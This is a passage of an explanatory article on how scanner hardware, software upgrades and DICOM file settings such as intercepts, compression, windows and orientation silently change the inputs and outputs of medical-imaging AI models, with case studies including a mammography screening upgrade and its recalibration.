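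A better scanner can therefore make a hospital's results less comparable. A patient's category may drop from one visit to the next without any change in the arteries, and a treatment threshold chosen on conventional CT may no longer select the same patients. Photon-counting scans have also caused visible failures, for example at Mayo Clinic, but a lower category that looks plausible would not trigger an error.

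### An ultrasound update that helped two models and harmed one

Shear wave elastography is an ultrasound technique that measures how fast a small mechanical wave travels through tissue. The wave travels faster in stiff tissue, and breast cancers tend to be stiff. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, trained models to classify breast masses on data from 1,288 patients, all measured with the original software. They then tested the models on 385 other patients whom a physician had measured with both the original and the updated software. The models' most important inputs are the measured wave speed and the patient's age, and they do not analyze images.

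The software update raised the average first measurement in the test group from 2.95 m/s to 4.80 m/s.

| Model | AUC, original software (95% interval) | AUC, updated software (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | 0.902 (0.872–0.933) | 0.941 (0.917–0.961) |
| **XGBoost** | 0.872 (0.833–0.906) | 0.934 (0.909–0.956) |
| **MARS** | 0.894 (0.862–0.924) | 0.847 (0.802–0.890) |

Two models performed better on data from updated software, though their training set contained no data from that version. The update extended the range of measurable speeds and was designed to display very stiff and very small masses better. The new readings therefore carry more information about cancer, which a model can use without retraining.

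The old software is also an imperfect baseline, because its readings in the test group already differed from the training data. The average speed in the training group was 4.02 m/s. The test group's old readings were about 1.1 m/s below that average, and its new readings were about 0.8 m/s above it. The groups differed in patients as well as software. The comparison of old and new readings within the 385 patients is still valid.

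The third model's decline is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Cai and colleagues expand its name, MARS, as "motivation, ability, role perceptions, situational factors", a term from management theory, but the statistical method is multivariate adaptive regression splines. It fits a line with bends in it, which continues at its last slope beyond the training data, so a wrong final slope could give the stiffest masses too low a score. XGBoost uses decision trees, which treat every reading above the last cut-off alike. That may explain the difference, but they did not test it.

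The researchers also calculated net benefit, which counts the cancers found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, nine false alarms cancel out one cancer found. Logistic regression did better with the new software at thresholds from 0.19 to 0.61 and from 0.67 to 0.89, but not below 0.19. A clinic that wants to miss very few cancers would use a low threshold, so it might see no improvement despite the higher AUC.

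### The same glass slides on several scanners

Digital pathology is well suited to paired tests because the same glass slide can be scanned on many scanners. Researchers at the company Lunit note in *SCORPION* (2025) that earlier work mostly tested models on scanners absent from their training, without checking whether the models' answers for the same tissue agreed across scanners. Their dataset contains 480 tissue samples, each imaged on five scanners.

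In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) scanned 339 prostate biopsy slides from Iraq on Hamamatsu, Leica and Grundium scanners and graded the cancer with three AI models. For every model, the grades from any two scanners agreed with a weighted kappa above 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is agreement by chance, and each disagreement is penalized by the square of its size. Pathologists grading the same slides agreed less with each other, at 0.799. The AI models could grade every slide, although staff had rescanned slides by hand when the automatic focus failed.

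Kappa can exceed 0.90 even when many slides change grade slightly. Suppose slides are spread evenly over six grades, from benign to the most aggressive cancer, and half of them move by one grade when the scanner changes. If the overall share of each grade stays the same, the weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/5.83, or about 0.91. A one-grade change can matter for treatment, so a hospital would also want to know how many slides changed grade and in which direction.

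Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, also found that the scanner had little effect. They measured the overlap between their model's tumour outlines and manual ones with the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas). On the same bowel cancer slides, the average ranged from 82.9% to 84.6% across five scanners. The kind of specimen mattered much more. Among 332 bladder samples, all from one scanner, the model marked no tumour in 108, probably because the tumour fragments were small.

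In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners and tested 14 feature extractors, networks that turn an image into numbers that a smaller model uses to make predictions. AUC remained largely similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so the same threshold could select different patients depending on the scanner. None of the 14 extractors was reliably robust to scanner changes. Those trained on both images and text were more robust than the others but were not among the best at the prediction tasks.

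Two of the extractors, UNI and Virchow2, also appear in the prostate study, where the grades agreed well across scanners. The two studies covered different organs and used different measures. Thiringer and colleagues looked at probabilities, whereas the prostate study compared grades, which change only when a score crosses a boundary. The amount of training data probably matters too. Muhammad Ali and colleagues trained their grading models on 51,247 slide images from Sweden and Norway, while the breast prediction models were trained on a public dataset of at most 825 patients.

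A smaller test on sarcomas, cancers of bone and soft tissue, suggests that extractors differ in how well they handle a change of scanner. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, the researchers scanned the same 112 cases on three scanners, trained a separate classifier on each set of images, and tested all the classifiers on images from an Aperio scanner. When the training images came from another make of scanner, accuracy dropped noticeably with four extractors but stayed high with TITAN and UNI-v2.

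### Different patients on different scanners

Many studies of scanner changes lack paired scans of the same patients. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) split each of seven public datasets into two groups by scanner manufacturer. They trained one model on each group, tested both models on both groups, and repeated this ten times. AUC was lower on the unfamiliar scanners in 11 of 14 settings. The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. They attribute the small effect in CT to more standardized acquisition. In MRI, timing settings that differ between scanners alter the contrast between tissues.

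When a model performs worse on the other group, the cause may be the unfamiliar images, patients who are harder to classify, or both. Comparing the two models on the same test images removes the difference in patients as a cause. The table rearranges some of the published averages to allow this comparison.

| Test images | AUC, trained on the same scanner group | AUC, trained on the other group | Difference |
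|---|---|---|---|
| **Prostate MRI, Siemens** | 0.791 | 0.657 | −0.134 |
| **Prostate MRI, other makes** | 0.692 | 0.505 | −0.187 |
| **Breast MRI, GE** | 0.836 | 0.796 | −0.040 |
| **Breast MRI, Siemens** | 0.791 | 0.764 | −0.027 |
| **Chest X-ray, make "3"** | 0.898 | 0.801 | −0.097 |
| **Chest X-ray, make "5"** | 0.917 | 0.880 | −0.037 |
| **Lung-nodule CT, GE** | 0.932 | 0.895 | −0.037 |
| **Lung-nodule CT, other makes** | 0.943 | 0.900 | −0.043 |

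The Siemens-trained prostate model had the worst result in the study, falling from 0.791 on Siemens images to 0.505, or chance, on images from the other scanners. But a model trained on those other scanners reached only 0.692 on their images, so about a third of the fall may have nothing to do with unfamiliar images. One of the three exceptions also no longer holds when the comparison is with a model trained on the scanner being tested. The Siemens-trained breast model did slightly better on GE images than on Siemens ones, but the GE-trained model scored 0.040 higher than it on GE images.

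The averages make the ranking of MRI, X-ray and CT look more certain than it is. The high MRI figure depends on the prostate dataset, since breast MRI lost 0.034 on average, less than the 0.040 for lung-nodule CT. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset.

The small CT effect is also consistent with Soliman's finding that a kernel can change a nodule's size category. AUC does not measure small changes in diameter, such as from 5.9 to 6.2 mm. For the lung-nodule task, Guo and colleagues kept only the nodules with the lowest or highest malignancy rating, which leaves out the borderline cases where small changes matter most. Kernels also vary between scanners of the same make, so splitting the data by manufacturer does not isolate their effect.

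An unpaired test can still identify the cause of a failure if researchers repair the model and run it on the same images again. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) did this with OCT, which uses near-infrared light to image the layers of the retina. In the system, from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, one network outlines the tissues and another uses the outline to recommend how urgently the patient needs a referral. The recommendations were wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned with the Topcon device used in training, and for 46.6% of 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg Spectralis device.

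The researchers then retrained the outlining network, adding 152 scans from the new device, and left the referral network unchanged. Wrong recommendations fell from 54 to four, an error rate of 3.4%. Both tests used the same 116 patients, so harder cases can't explain the original failure.

The network had labelled the unfamiliar appearance as additional retinal layers, and the system's five copies of the network drew very different outlines of the same scan. A clinician could have noticed this disagreement by opening the outlines, but the failure was silent for anyone who read only the referral advice.

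The original system did much better on another new device, a Zeiss Cirrus, giving wrong recommendations for ten of 61 scans (16.4%). Retraining with just six outlined scans reduced the number of errors to six (9.8%).

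## Tests of file formats and export settings

A file setting can change a model's input even when the patient, scanner and reconstruction stay the same. A DICOM file stores each pixel as a whole number, and software needs several header fields to turn that number into a brightness or a measurement. If a hospital's new export writes one of these fields differently and the model's preprocessing ignores it, the radiologist may see a normal image while the model receives a distorted one.

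The DICOM standard defines most of these conversions exactly, so anyone can calculate how a misread field changes the pixels, but finding out how much the model's answers change as a result requires an experiment.

### How software reads the pixels

To decode a file, software first reads the transfer syntax, a code for how the file packs its data, including any compression. It also needs to know how many bits hold each value and whether values can be negative. For CT, DICOM (2026) sets aside 16 bits per pixel and allows 12 to 16 of them to hold the value. The same 16 bits can mean −1,000 if read as signed or 64,536 if read as unsigned. If a file stores Hounsfield units directly and a program ignores the sign, the air around the patient becomes brighter than a titanium implant, while tissue above 0 HU keeps its correct value.

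The rescale slope and intercept then convert the stored numbers into physical units such as HU. The photometric interpretation determines whether the lowest value appears white (MONOCHROME1) or black (MONOCHROME2), and a CT file may use either. Finally, the viewer spreads a range of values, called the display window, over the available greys. In the DICOM (2024) formula, values below the window get the minimum output and values above it get the maximum.

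Pixel spacing is the distance in millimetres between the centres of neighbouring pixels. The orientation and position fields give the angle and location of each slice in the patient's body. For digital X-rays, including mammograms, another field separates raw images from processed ones. Raw images, labelled "for processing", include only corrections for the detector. Processed images, labelled "for presentation", are ready for a radiologist to view, often after the manufacturer's software has sharpened them.

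Programs vary in what they check, so the table shows typical outcomes.

| Field | Change that usually raises an error | Change that can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Transfer syntax** | The decoder doesn't support the new compression | The archive switches from lossless to lossy compression under the same code |
| **Bits stored and sign** | The amount of pixel data doesn't fit the header | Negative values turn into large positive ones |
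| **Rescale slope and intercept** | The fields are missing | The pipeline assumes the old intercept |
| **Photometric interpretation** | A colour image reaches a greyscale model | Black and white swap |
| **Display window** | Rarely any | An 8-bit export uses a different window |
| **Pixel spacing** | The field is missing and the software requires it | The software assumes 1 mm |
| **Orientation and position** | Slices point in different directions or leave gaps | Left and right swap, or slices stack in reverse |
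| **Raw or processed X-ray** | A routing rule excludes the other type | The manufacturer changes the processing |

A hospital can easily tell raw mammograms from processed ones, because DICOM gives the two types different class identifiers and labels. A change in the processing is much harder to detect. According to NEMA, the standard doesn't specify what processing a "for presentation" image has undergone and leaves manufacturers to record the details in private fields. A software update can therefore alter every mammogram without changing the label. The sharpening that Roschewitz and colleagues simulated would be a change of this kind.

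### A hard-coded CT intercept

The conversion for CT is a single line:

CT value = stored value × slope + intercept

CT files commonly store numbers that can't be negative, so they need a negative intercept to represent air, as Kitware's *DICOM Rescale Intercept / Rescale Slope and ITK* explains. Suppose every training file had a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, and the developer wrote −1024 into the preprocessing code instead of reading the intercept from each file. The table shows four exports of tissue with a true value of 40 HU.

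| Intercept in the file | Stored value | Value that the pipeline calculates |
|---|---|---|
| **−1024** | 1,064 | 40 HU |
| **−1000** | 1,040 | 16 HU |
| **0** | 40 | −984 HU |
| **−8192** | 8,232 | 7,208 HU |

The last intercept is realistic. For multi-energy CT images in Hounsfield units, DICOM recommends −1024 when the file stores 12 bits per pixel and −8192 when it stores 16. The wider range is useful because sharp kernels can produce values below −4000 HU and titanium can exceed 15,000 HU, and clipping these values to a 12-bit range can disrupt later analysis. But switching to the 16-bit format on a new photon-counting scanner could break a hospital pipeline that had worked for years.

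Multi-energy scans can also include images that aren't in Hounsfield units. One recommended format stores electron density relative to water in thousandths, so water has a stored value of 1,000. A pipeline that ignores the units field would read water as 1,000 HU, similar to dense bone.

Large errors have a fair chance of being noticed. With an intercept of 0, soft tissue reads as −984 HU, close to air, and a program that outlines organs would probably find none. The 24-unit error is more dangerous because the results remain plausible. In the fatty-liver example, a healthy liver at 60 HU would read 36, below the report template's threshold of 40. If liver readings average 60 HU with a standard deviation of 10, the share below the threshold would rise from 2.3% to about 66%. The template's other criterion, a liver more than 10 HU below the spleen, would be unaffected because both organs shift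 by the same amount, so a sudden disagreement between the two criteria would be a useful clue.

In head CT, 24 units is about the difference between brain and fresh blood. Brain measures roughly 35 HU and fresh blood roughly 60 HU, although real values vary with the patient and the age of the bleed. The faulty pipeline would read the blood as 36, a normal value for brain, and the brain as 11. If the code assumed −1000 and the file had −1024, the error would go the other way, and healthy brain would read as 59.

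The model's response depends on its preprocessing. Blood and brain still differ by 25 HU, so a model that rescales each scan by that scan's mean and standard deviation may give the same answer as before. If the model uses a fixed scale instead, the bleed it receives has the brightness of normal brain.

In PET, which maps a radioactive tracer in the body, the slope and intercept often vary between slices, because a slice with a tumour can contain far higher activity than its neighbours. If a program reads a slope of 0.5 from the first slice and applies it to a tumour slice whose slope is 2, the tumour appears a quarter as active as it is.

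### When a decoder fails

An unsupported compression usually stops the pipeline with an error. The DICOM committee approved a faster version of JPEG 2000, an image compression method with lossless and lossy modes, in *HTJ2K Transfer Syntax* (2023). *Handling of compressed pixel data*, from the documentation of the widely used Python library pydicom, lists only one decoding package that supports the faster version. If a hospital switched its archive to the new format, a model installed with a different package could reject every scan.

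These errors can be specific. In a test run reported in NVIDIA's *Accelerated DICOM Decoding with nvImageCodec and pydicom*, one file failed with a message that its transfer syntax was missing. If the pipeline logs such a message, the failure is a visible rejection.

Disagreements between the header and the compressed data are less predictable. In the forum post *Clinical DICOM loading error, PixelData larger than remaining bytes in file*, a user of the imaging program 3D Slicer described a file whose header listed 12 bits per pixel when the JPEG 2000 data had 16. The images looked fine, but the program's metadata search stopped working, and pydicom issued only a warning. When the two disagree, DICOM recommends that the decoder follow the compressed data and treat the header values as suggestions. Software that follows the header instead may handle the same file differently.

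Successful decoding doesn't guarantee correct pixels. The pydicom developers say they cannot guarantee the output of the decoding packages and advise users to verify it by other means. They recommend against one package, Pillow, because it alters decoded images in ways that are not always reversible. Replacing one decoder with another can therefore change the model's input, even when scanner and archive settings stay the same.

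### How much compression a model tolerates

Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail, and the transfer syntax may not show that an image has been compressed this way. The general JPEG 2000 transfer syntax covers both lossless and lossy data, according to DICOM (2024), and the faster version leaves the choice to the sender. The standard sets no limit on how much loss is clinically acceptable. An archive administrator can increase the compression without changing the transfer syntax, so a check that reads only the transfer syntax would miss the change.

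Research on lossy compression has long focused on human readers. *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, which tested AI software on chest radiographs, cites several reports on doctors' diagnostic performance but found no earlier reports on AI.

*Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* degraded wrist X-rays in several ways and tested how well a model still detected fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The model maintained 90% accuracy when JPEG compression reduced the file size by up to 70%, and its accuracy was above 81% after a 90% reduction. The error rate nearly doubled between those two settings, from about 10% to almost 19%, although the paper calls the network "surprisingly resilient". Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the additional errors were missed fractures or false alarms.

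Image-quality scores are a poor substitute for this kind of test. The most common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error) decibels for 8-bit images, so a higher PSNR means a smaller average error. In the scaphoid experiment, blurring reduced accuracy by 5% to 12% compared with other kinds of damage at a similar PSNR. Blurring removes edges, and a fracture often appears as little more than a thin line.

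*Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* measured image quality on lung cancer slides with SSIM, PIQE and PSNR. SSIM compares the structure of the compressed and original images, and a score of 1 means they are identical. PIQE estimates visible quality without using the original, and lower scores are better. For each PSNR value, the table adds the approximate pixel error it implies, on a scale of 255 grey levels.

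| Compression rate | PSNR | Implied pixel error | SSIM | PIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (lossless)** | – | 0 | 1.0 | 21.02 |
| **5** | 39.80 dB | 2.6 | 0.994 | 19.24 |
| **20** | 28.69 dB | 9.4 | 0.926 | 32.18 |
| **40** | 25.13 dB | 14.1 | 0.845 | 44.19 |
| **80** | 22.62 dB | 18.9 | 0.729 | 64.04 |

At a compression rate of 5, the PIQE score was slightly better than for the lossless images, probably because compression removed some noise. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that its images had improved, even though they had lost information.

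*Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images* (2026) found that compression by neural networks can also produce artefacts in images of pathology slides. One example patch contains brown colours, which are unusual with the standard stain, and the paper suggests that these colours may help explain why some of the networks performed poorly. The best networks matched the newer format JPEG-XL on average PSNR and SSIM, but their worst images had a lower SSIM. Average scores can hide a few badly altered images, and a single altered region may change a diagnosis.

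Other experiments are less informative about an installed model. *MRIComp4Flow* (2026) trained networks that generate synthetic brain MRI on compressed scans. JPEG 2000 preserved the main tumour anatomy at compression ratios up to 20:1, but ratios of 50:1 and 100:1 smoothed fine texture and left ringing at edges. The networks learned from compressed images, so the results can't show how a diagnostic model responds when compression begins after training. *Is the diagnostic model based on convolutional neural network superior*, a study of a liver disease in infants, tested two models on ultrasound images that the archive had compressed. The models classified 88.3% and 86.4% of images correctly (p = 0.560), but this comparison between models doesn't measure the effect of compression.

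### Fewer grey levels and different windows

Many pipelines convert medical images to 8 bits, which leaves 256 values. A 12-bit CT has 4,096, so converting the full range evenly makes each grey level cover 16 HU. With an intercept of −1024, all pixels from 32 to 47 HU become identical, and the fatty-liver threshold of 40 HU is in the middle of that range. An average over the whole liver may stay reasonably accurate because noise spreads the pixels over several levels, but a small, faint lesion has fewer pixels to average.

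*WindowNet* (2023) compared models trained on 12-bit and 8-bit chest X-rays. The average AUC was 0.772 at 12 bits and 0.759 at 8 bits, and performance was better at 12 bits in 12 of the 14 diagnostic categories. The difference is small, but the researchers tested each model on the same format it was trained on. A model trained on 12-bit images might do worse when given 8-bit ones, and this comparison can't show by how much.

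The choice of window had a larger effect for some findings. With the best fixed window, the AUC for lung lesions rose from 0.682 to 0.720, while the AUC for fractures fell from 0.710 to 0.706. Part of the gain may come from picking the best of several windows for each finding. Still, no single window suited every finding, so a hospital that changes the window in its exports could make one model more accurate and another less accurate.

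An export can change the window by accident. The image-analysis program *QICOM* (2026) exports PNG slices with whatever window is on screen, and its documentation describes them as suitable for figures but not for measurement. Its TIFF export keeps the physical values. Under the DICOM formula, a window centred on 40 HU and 80 HU wide gives blood at 60 HU a grey level of 194 and brain at 35 HU a level of 113, a difference of 81. If the width is 400 HU, the levels are 141 and 125, a difference of 16. Both exports are valid PNG files, so a decoder would accept either.

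A DICOM file can also list several alternative windows. A pipeline that always uses the first will produce different images if a software update changes the order.

### Inverted greys and misread colours

A program that ignores the photometric interpretation field can give the model a negative of the image. In a 12-bit X-ray, a pixel value of v becomes 4,095 − v. The radiologist's viewer applies the field correctly and shows a normal picture, so nobody has a reason to suspect the model's input.

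The likely harm is easiest to calculate for a simple model that standardizes each image and then takes a weighted sum of its pixels. Inversion reverses the sign of every standardized pixel, which reverses the ranking of the patients, so an AUC of 0.96 would become 0.04. A deep network's response to an inverted image is harder to predict because the network does not compute a simple weighted sum. Developers can make a network less sensitive to inversion by including inverted images in training, but reading the field is simpler.

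Colour images carry a similar risk. Some files store red, green and blue values, while others store one brightness value and two colour values. In the usual 8-bit version of the second format, white is stored as 255, 128 and 128. If a program reads these as red, green and blue, white turns pink. On a pathology slide, blank glass would then resemble tissue stained with eosin, the pink dye in the standard stain. *Handling of compressed image data*, from an older pydicom manual, warned that pydicom's decompression function updated the transfer syntax but not the photometric interpretation, the colour-format label, which might then no longer match the pixels.

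Slide conversion adds more steps at which colour can change. To avoid loss, the DICOM standard lets software keep the red, green and blue values when it converts a slide from a manufacturer's own format. Software can record a colour profile, which describes the actual colours those values represent, in the header of a stand-alone JPEG 2000 file, but that header isn't part of the compressed data inside a DICOM file. If the conversion drops the profile, the same values from two scanners can represent slightly different pinks.

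### Spacing and orientation

Errors in pixel spacing change measurements without changing how the image looks. For example, a nodule that is 10 pixels wide measures 7 mm if the pixels are 0.7 mm apart. A PNG file may have no spacing information, and software that assumes 1 mm would report 10 mm, which is above the Fleischner threshold of 8 mm. *QICOM* also assigns a spacing of 1 to images without geometry, but it marks the true spacing as unknown, so a later program can reject the scan for that reason.

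In DICOM, each slice must have a position, but the slice thickness field may be empty and the field for spacing between slices is optional. Thickness can also differ from spacing, because CT slices can overlap. If a scan has 3 mm slices every 1.5 mm, software that uses the thickness as the spacing would double the measured volume of every organ. Calculating the spacing from the slice positions avoids this error.

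Orientation errors can put a correct finding in the wrong place. A program that ignores the orientation field may reverse left and right. The brain is nearly symmetrical, so a mirrored head CT can look normal, and the model might report a bleed on the wrong side with high confidence. A mirrored chest scan is easier to notice because the heart appears on the wrong side.

### Wrong labels and automatic relabelling

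Labels such as the series description don't affect how software reads the pixels, but they often determine which model receives the image. In the chest X-ray files that Selby and colleagues examined, far more descriptions omitted the projection than labeled a side view as frontal. The wrong labels are more dangerous, however, because a routing rule may skip a file whose projection is missing but would send a mislabeled side view to a model trained only on frontal images.

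Routers can also change header fields in transit. Erdal and colleagues describe a function called tag morphing, which edits these fields so that files with nonstandard content can pass to the next program. This can prevent decoder errors, but the archived copy may then have a different header from the one the model received. An investigator who examines only the archive could look for the fault in the wrong place.

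Automatic relabelling replaces inconsistent labels with standard ones. EMJ's *AI DICOM Standardisation Reduces Radiology Reading Times* reports on a 2026 study in which Tariq and colleagues evaluated a commercial tool that does this. Reviewers checked its labels on 422 radiographs and 1,503 CT series. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 100% for the body part, 91% to 100% for the imaging plane and 88% to 100% for the protocol, depending on the category.

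The study also compared reading times at a teleradiology company for 10,966 examinations before the tool's introduction and 10,342 after it. Average times fell by 8% to 22% for four kinds of CT, including head and abdomen, but did not change significantly for chest CT. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the new labels caused the decrease, and shorter reading times aren't evidence that AI models received the right images.

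A relabelling tool used for AI routing can reduce missing results but may send some series to the wrong model. It might have prevented the missing results that followed the renaming of an MRI series at Mayo Clinic, because the router would have received a standard name. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 series without usable labels, and the tool labels 95% of them correctly. The right model can now receive 950 series that previously reached no model, but the other 50 may reach the wrong model and get a plausible answer. A separate check of the pixels, like the one for contrast agent at Pennsylvania, could reject some of those 50 before the model runs.

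## One screening service before and after a scanner software upgrade

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) provides an unusually clear record of how a real scanner upgrade affected a commercial model's results on mammograms from a breast screening service in north-east Scotland. The researchers ran version 2.0.1 of Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored mammograms that NHS Grampian had taken between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia had no part in anyone's care. Two human readers had examined each woman's images at the time, and a third had settled disagreements. The researchers compared Mia's answers with those of the human readers.

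The dataset contains 55,916 screens from women aged about 50 to 70. The human readers recalled 5.0% of them and found 450 cancers. Another 156 women had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between two screening rounds. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions X-ray units, and the researchers knew of no differences between the units when they started. Kheiron ran the model without access to the outcomes, and university data scientists linked the scores to the outcomes in a secure system that the company could not enter.

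### A preset threshold on an unfamiliar machine

Mia gives each screen a score from 0 to 1. At its preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 26,671 women (47.7%), including 438 of the 450 with cancer. It ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but no screening service could recall almost half of its participants. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several kinds of machine, including an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

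The threshold was already much too low for these machines before the software upgrade, so the upgrade accounts for only part of the excess. The first human reader's results cover 45,660 screens before the upgrade and 10,256 after it. Even if Mia had recalled every woman in the later group, its other 16,415 recalls would have come from the earlier group, which is 36% of that group.

To find a local threshold, Kheiron received a calibration set of 16,204 screens. It looked for the threshold t that minimizes

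|TPR(t) + FPR(t) − 1|

TPR is the sensitivity, and FPR is the share of healthy women who score above the threshold, or 1 minus the specificity. The expression is zero when sensitivity and specificity are equal. This gave a threshold of 0.2938.

### A step on each upgraded unit

With this threshold, the researchers plotted Mia's recall rate for each X-ray unit over time. On four of the five units, the rate rose abruptly and stayed high. The image headers showed that the rise coincided with a change in Hologic's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed. The table gives the lowest and highest monthly recall rates for each software version.

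| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia, lowest month** | 8.3% (63 of 760) | 23.8% (79 of 332) |
| **Mia, highest month** | 13.2% (183 of 1,382) | 38.6% (86 of 223) |
| **First reader, lowest month** | 3.8% (37 of 966) | 2.5% (7 of 282) |
| **First reader, highest month** | 6.9% (84 of 1,218) | 7.9% (13 of 164) |

Mia's highest monthly recall rate on the old software is far below its lowest on the new software. These figures leave out the screens that Kheiron used for calibration, so the increase does not come from how the company chose the threshold. Some of the spread on version 1.8 is probably chance, because the monthly samples are small. If the true recall rate were 30%, the standard error for a month with 223 screens would be about 3 percentage points. Chance probably also explains the first reader's wider range after the upgrade.

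The first reader's results help check for a change in case mix, because the first reader read the same women's mammograms. In the published counts for the three-year dataset, the first reader's recall rate was 5.5% before the upgrade and 4.9% after it. Sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. The readers also found fewer cancers after the upgrade, 6.4 per 1,000 screens compared with 8.4 before. These counts are evidence against an increase in disease, which would have raised Mia's scores.

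### Why staggered dates help

If a service upgrades all its machines on one day, anything else that changed around that day, such as which women were invited or the archive's export settings, could explain a jump in recalls. In Grampian, the upgrades happened at different times. The researchers' code estimates the dates as September 2016 for Unit 4, and February, March and May 2019 for Units 1, 2 and 3. Unit 5, a mobile unit, kept the old software throughout.

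For 29 months, Unit 4 ran version 1.8 while the other units in the same service ran version 1.7, with the same pool of readers and the same AI model. A change that affected the whole service in September 2016 would have raised the recall rate on every unit. A cause other than the upgrade could explain the full pattern only if it affected Unit 4 in 2016 and the other three units more than two years later, each around its own upgrade date.

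An analyst can turn this comparison into a number:

effect = (change on the upgraded unit) − (change on the other units over the same period)

If Unit 4's recall rate had risen from 11% to 31% while the rate on units not yet upgraded rose from 11% to 12%, the estimated effect of the upgrade would be 20 − 1 = 19 percentage points. If all the units had been upgraded on the same date, there would be no comparison units and the 1-point change could not be calculated. De Vries and colleagues give monthly ranges and a plot for each upgraded unit, but no estimate of this kind.

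The dates of the four upgrades are somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests, because three fell within about three months and most of the separation in time comes from Unit 4. A change across the whole service in spring 2019 could have looked much like those three upgrades. Unit 5 would be the natural comparison for that period, but it contributed only 839 of the 45,444 screens in the test set, and the published plot leaves it out.

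Staggered upgrade dates also cannot separate the effect of the new software from the effects of other changes made at the same visit. If the engineer who installed version 1.8 also recalibrated the detector or changed a processing setting, every unit would show the same step change at its upgrade visit. The researchers note that the upgrade included several enhancements that may affect how images look, but they did not isolate the one responsible. That would take a controlled comparison, such as processing the same raw images with both versions.

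### One threshold for each software version

Kheiron fixed the problem by splitting the calibration data by software version and choosing a threshold for each part, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The first part had 9,672 screens with 118 cancers, and the second had 6,341 screens with 97 cancers. Cancers were so scarce on the new software that the company needed 35 additional cases from Unit 4. It also had to relax its definition of a healthy woman, from one with a clear screen three years later for version 1.7 to any woman without a cancer diagnosis for version 1.8.

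The researchers then tested the new thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for calibration, including 303 with cancer.

| | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, version-specific thresholds | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| **Specificity** | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| **Recall rate** | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| **Women recalled** | 21,929 | 5,896 | 2,446 |
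| **Cancers recalled** | 298 | 277 | 261 |

The new thresholds avoid 16,033 recalls and miss 21 more cancers, or about 760 fewer recalls for each additional missed cancer. Mia would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader. It would also have recalled more of the cancers, although the difference in sensitivity is not statistically significant (p = 0.067). The UK considers a recall rate below 9% acceptable, but that limit applies to the final decision of two readers with arbitration, so a single reader's rate can reasonably be higher.

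Mia would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women in the test set who later had an interval cancer. For 17 of the 47, specialists who reviewed the earlier mammogram could not see a lesion, so it is unclear whether recalling these 17 women would have led to a diagnosis.

Unit 4 is the best test of the higher threshold, because it ran version 1.8 for all but the first five months of the dataset. Its recall rate was 12.9%, almost the same as the 12.8% on Unit 1, which ran version 1.7 until the last two months. The two thresholds therefore evened out the recall rates, but it is much less certain that they preserved sensitivity. Mia would have recalled 26 of 31 cancers on Unit 4 (83.9%, 95% confidence interval 66% to 95%), compared with between 90.5% and 93.6% of cancers on Units 1 to 3. The lower sensitivity on Unit 4 could be due to chance or to a threshold that is slightly too high.

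De Vries and colleagues give only one AUC for both software versions together, so readers cannot tell whether the upgrade only raised the scores or also made the model worse at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue. A separate threshold can fully fix the problem only if the upgrade did no more than raise the scores.

The study covers one product in one service, and the company that sells the product chose the thresholds. Two of the company's employees co-authored the paper. The researchers call for independent tests of whether the same thresholds work at other sites with the same machine and software.

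A clinic that adopts version-specific thresholds should select them using the software version in the image header. The study's code selects them using the unit and an estimated upgrade date, which works for stored images but is risky in live use. If an upgrade were delayed by a month, Mia would apply the threshold of 0.4319 to images from version 1.7 and recall too few women.

The number of software versions is a further difficulty. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) found four versions for the Selenia Dimensions alone in a mammography dataset, ranging from 136 studies with version 1.3 to 2,248 with version 1.9. At Grampian's rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 screens, 136 screens would contain about one cancer, too few to choose a threshold.

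### Score alignment

Kheiron's repair needed confirmed cancers, which accumulate slowly, but the method of Roschewitz and colleagues needs only the model's scores. It replaces each score from the new images with the old score at the same rank. For example, a score higher than 90% of the new scores is replaced with the score that was higher than 90% of the old ones.

The formula uses cumulative distributions. F_new(s) is the share of new scores at or below s, and F_ref is the same function for the reference scores. The aligned score is

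s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

The inner function converts the new score into a rank, and the outer function converts that rank into a score on the old scale. The method interpolates linearly between known points. The table shows an invented example in which an upgrade has raised the scores.

| Share of women at or below the score | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **80%** | 0.15 | 0.30 |
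| **90%** | 0.27 | 0.43 |
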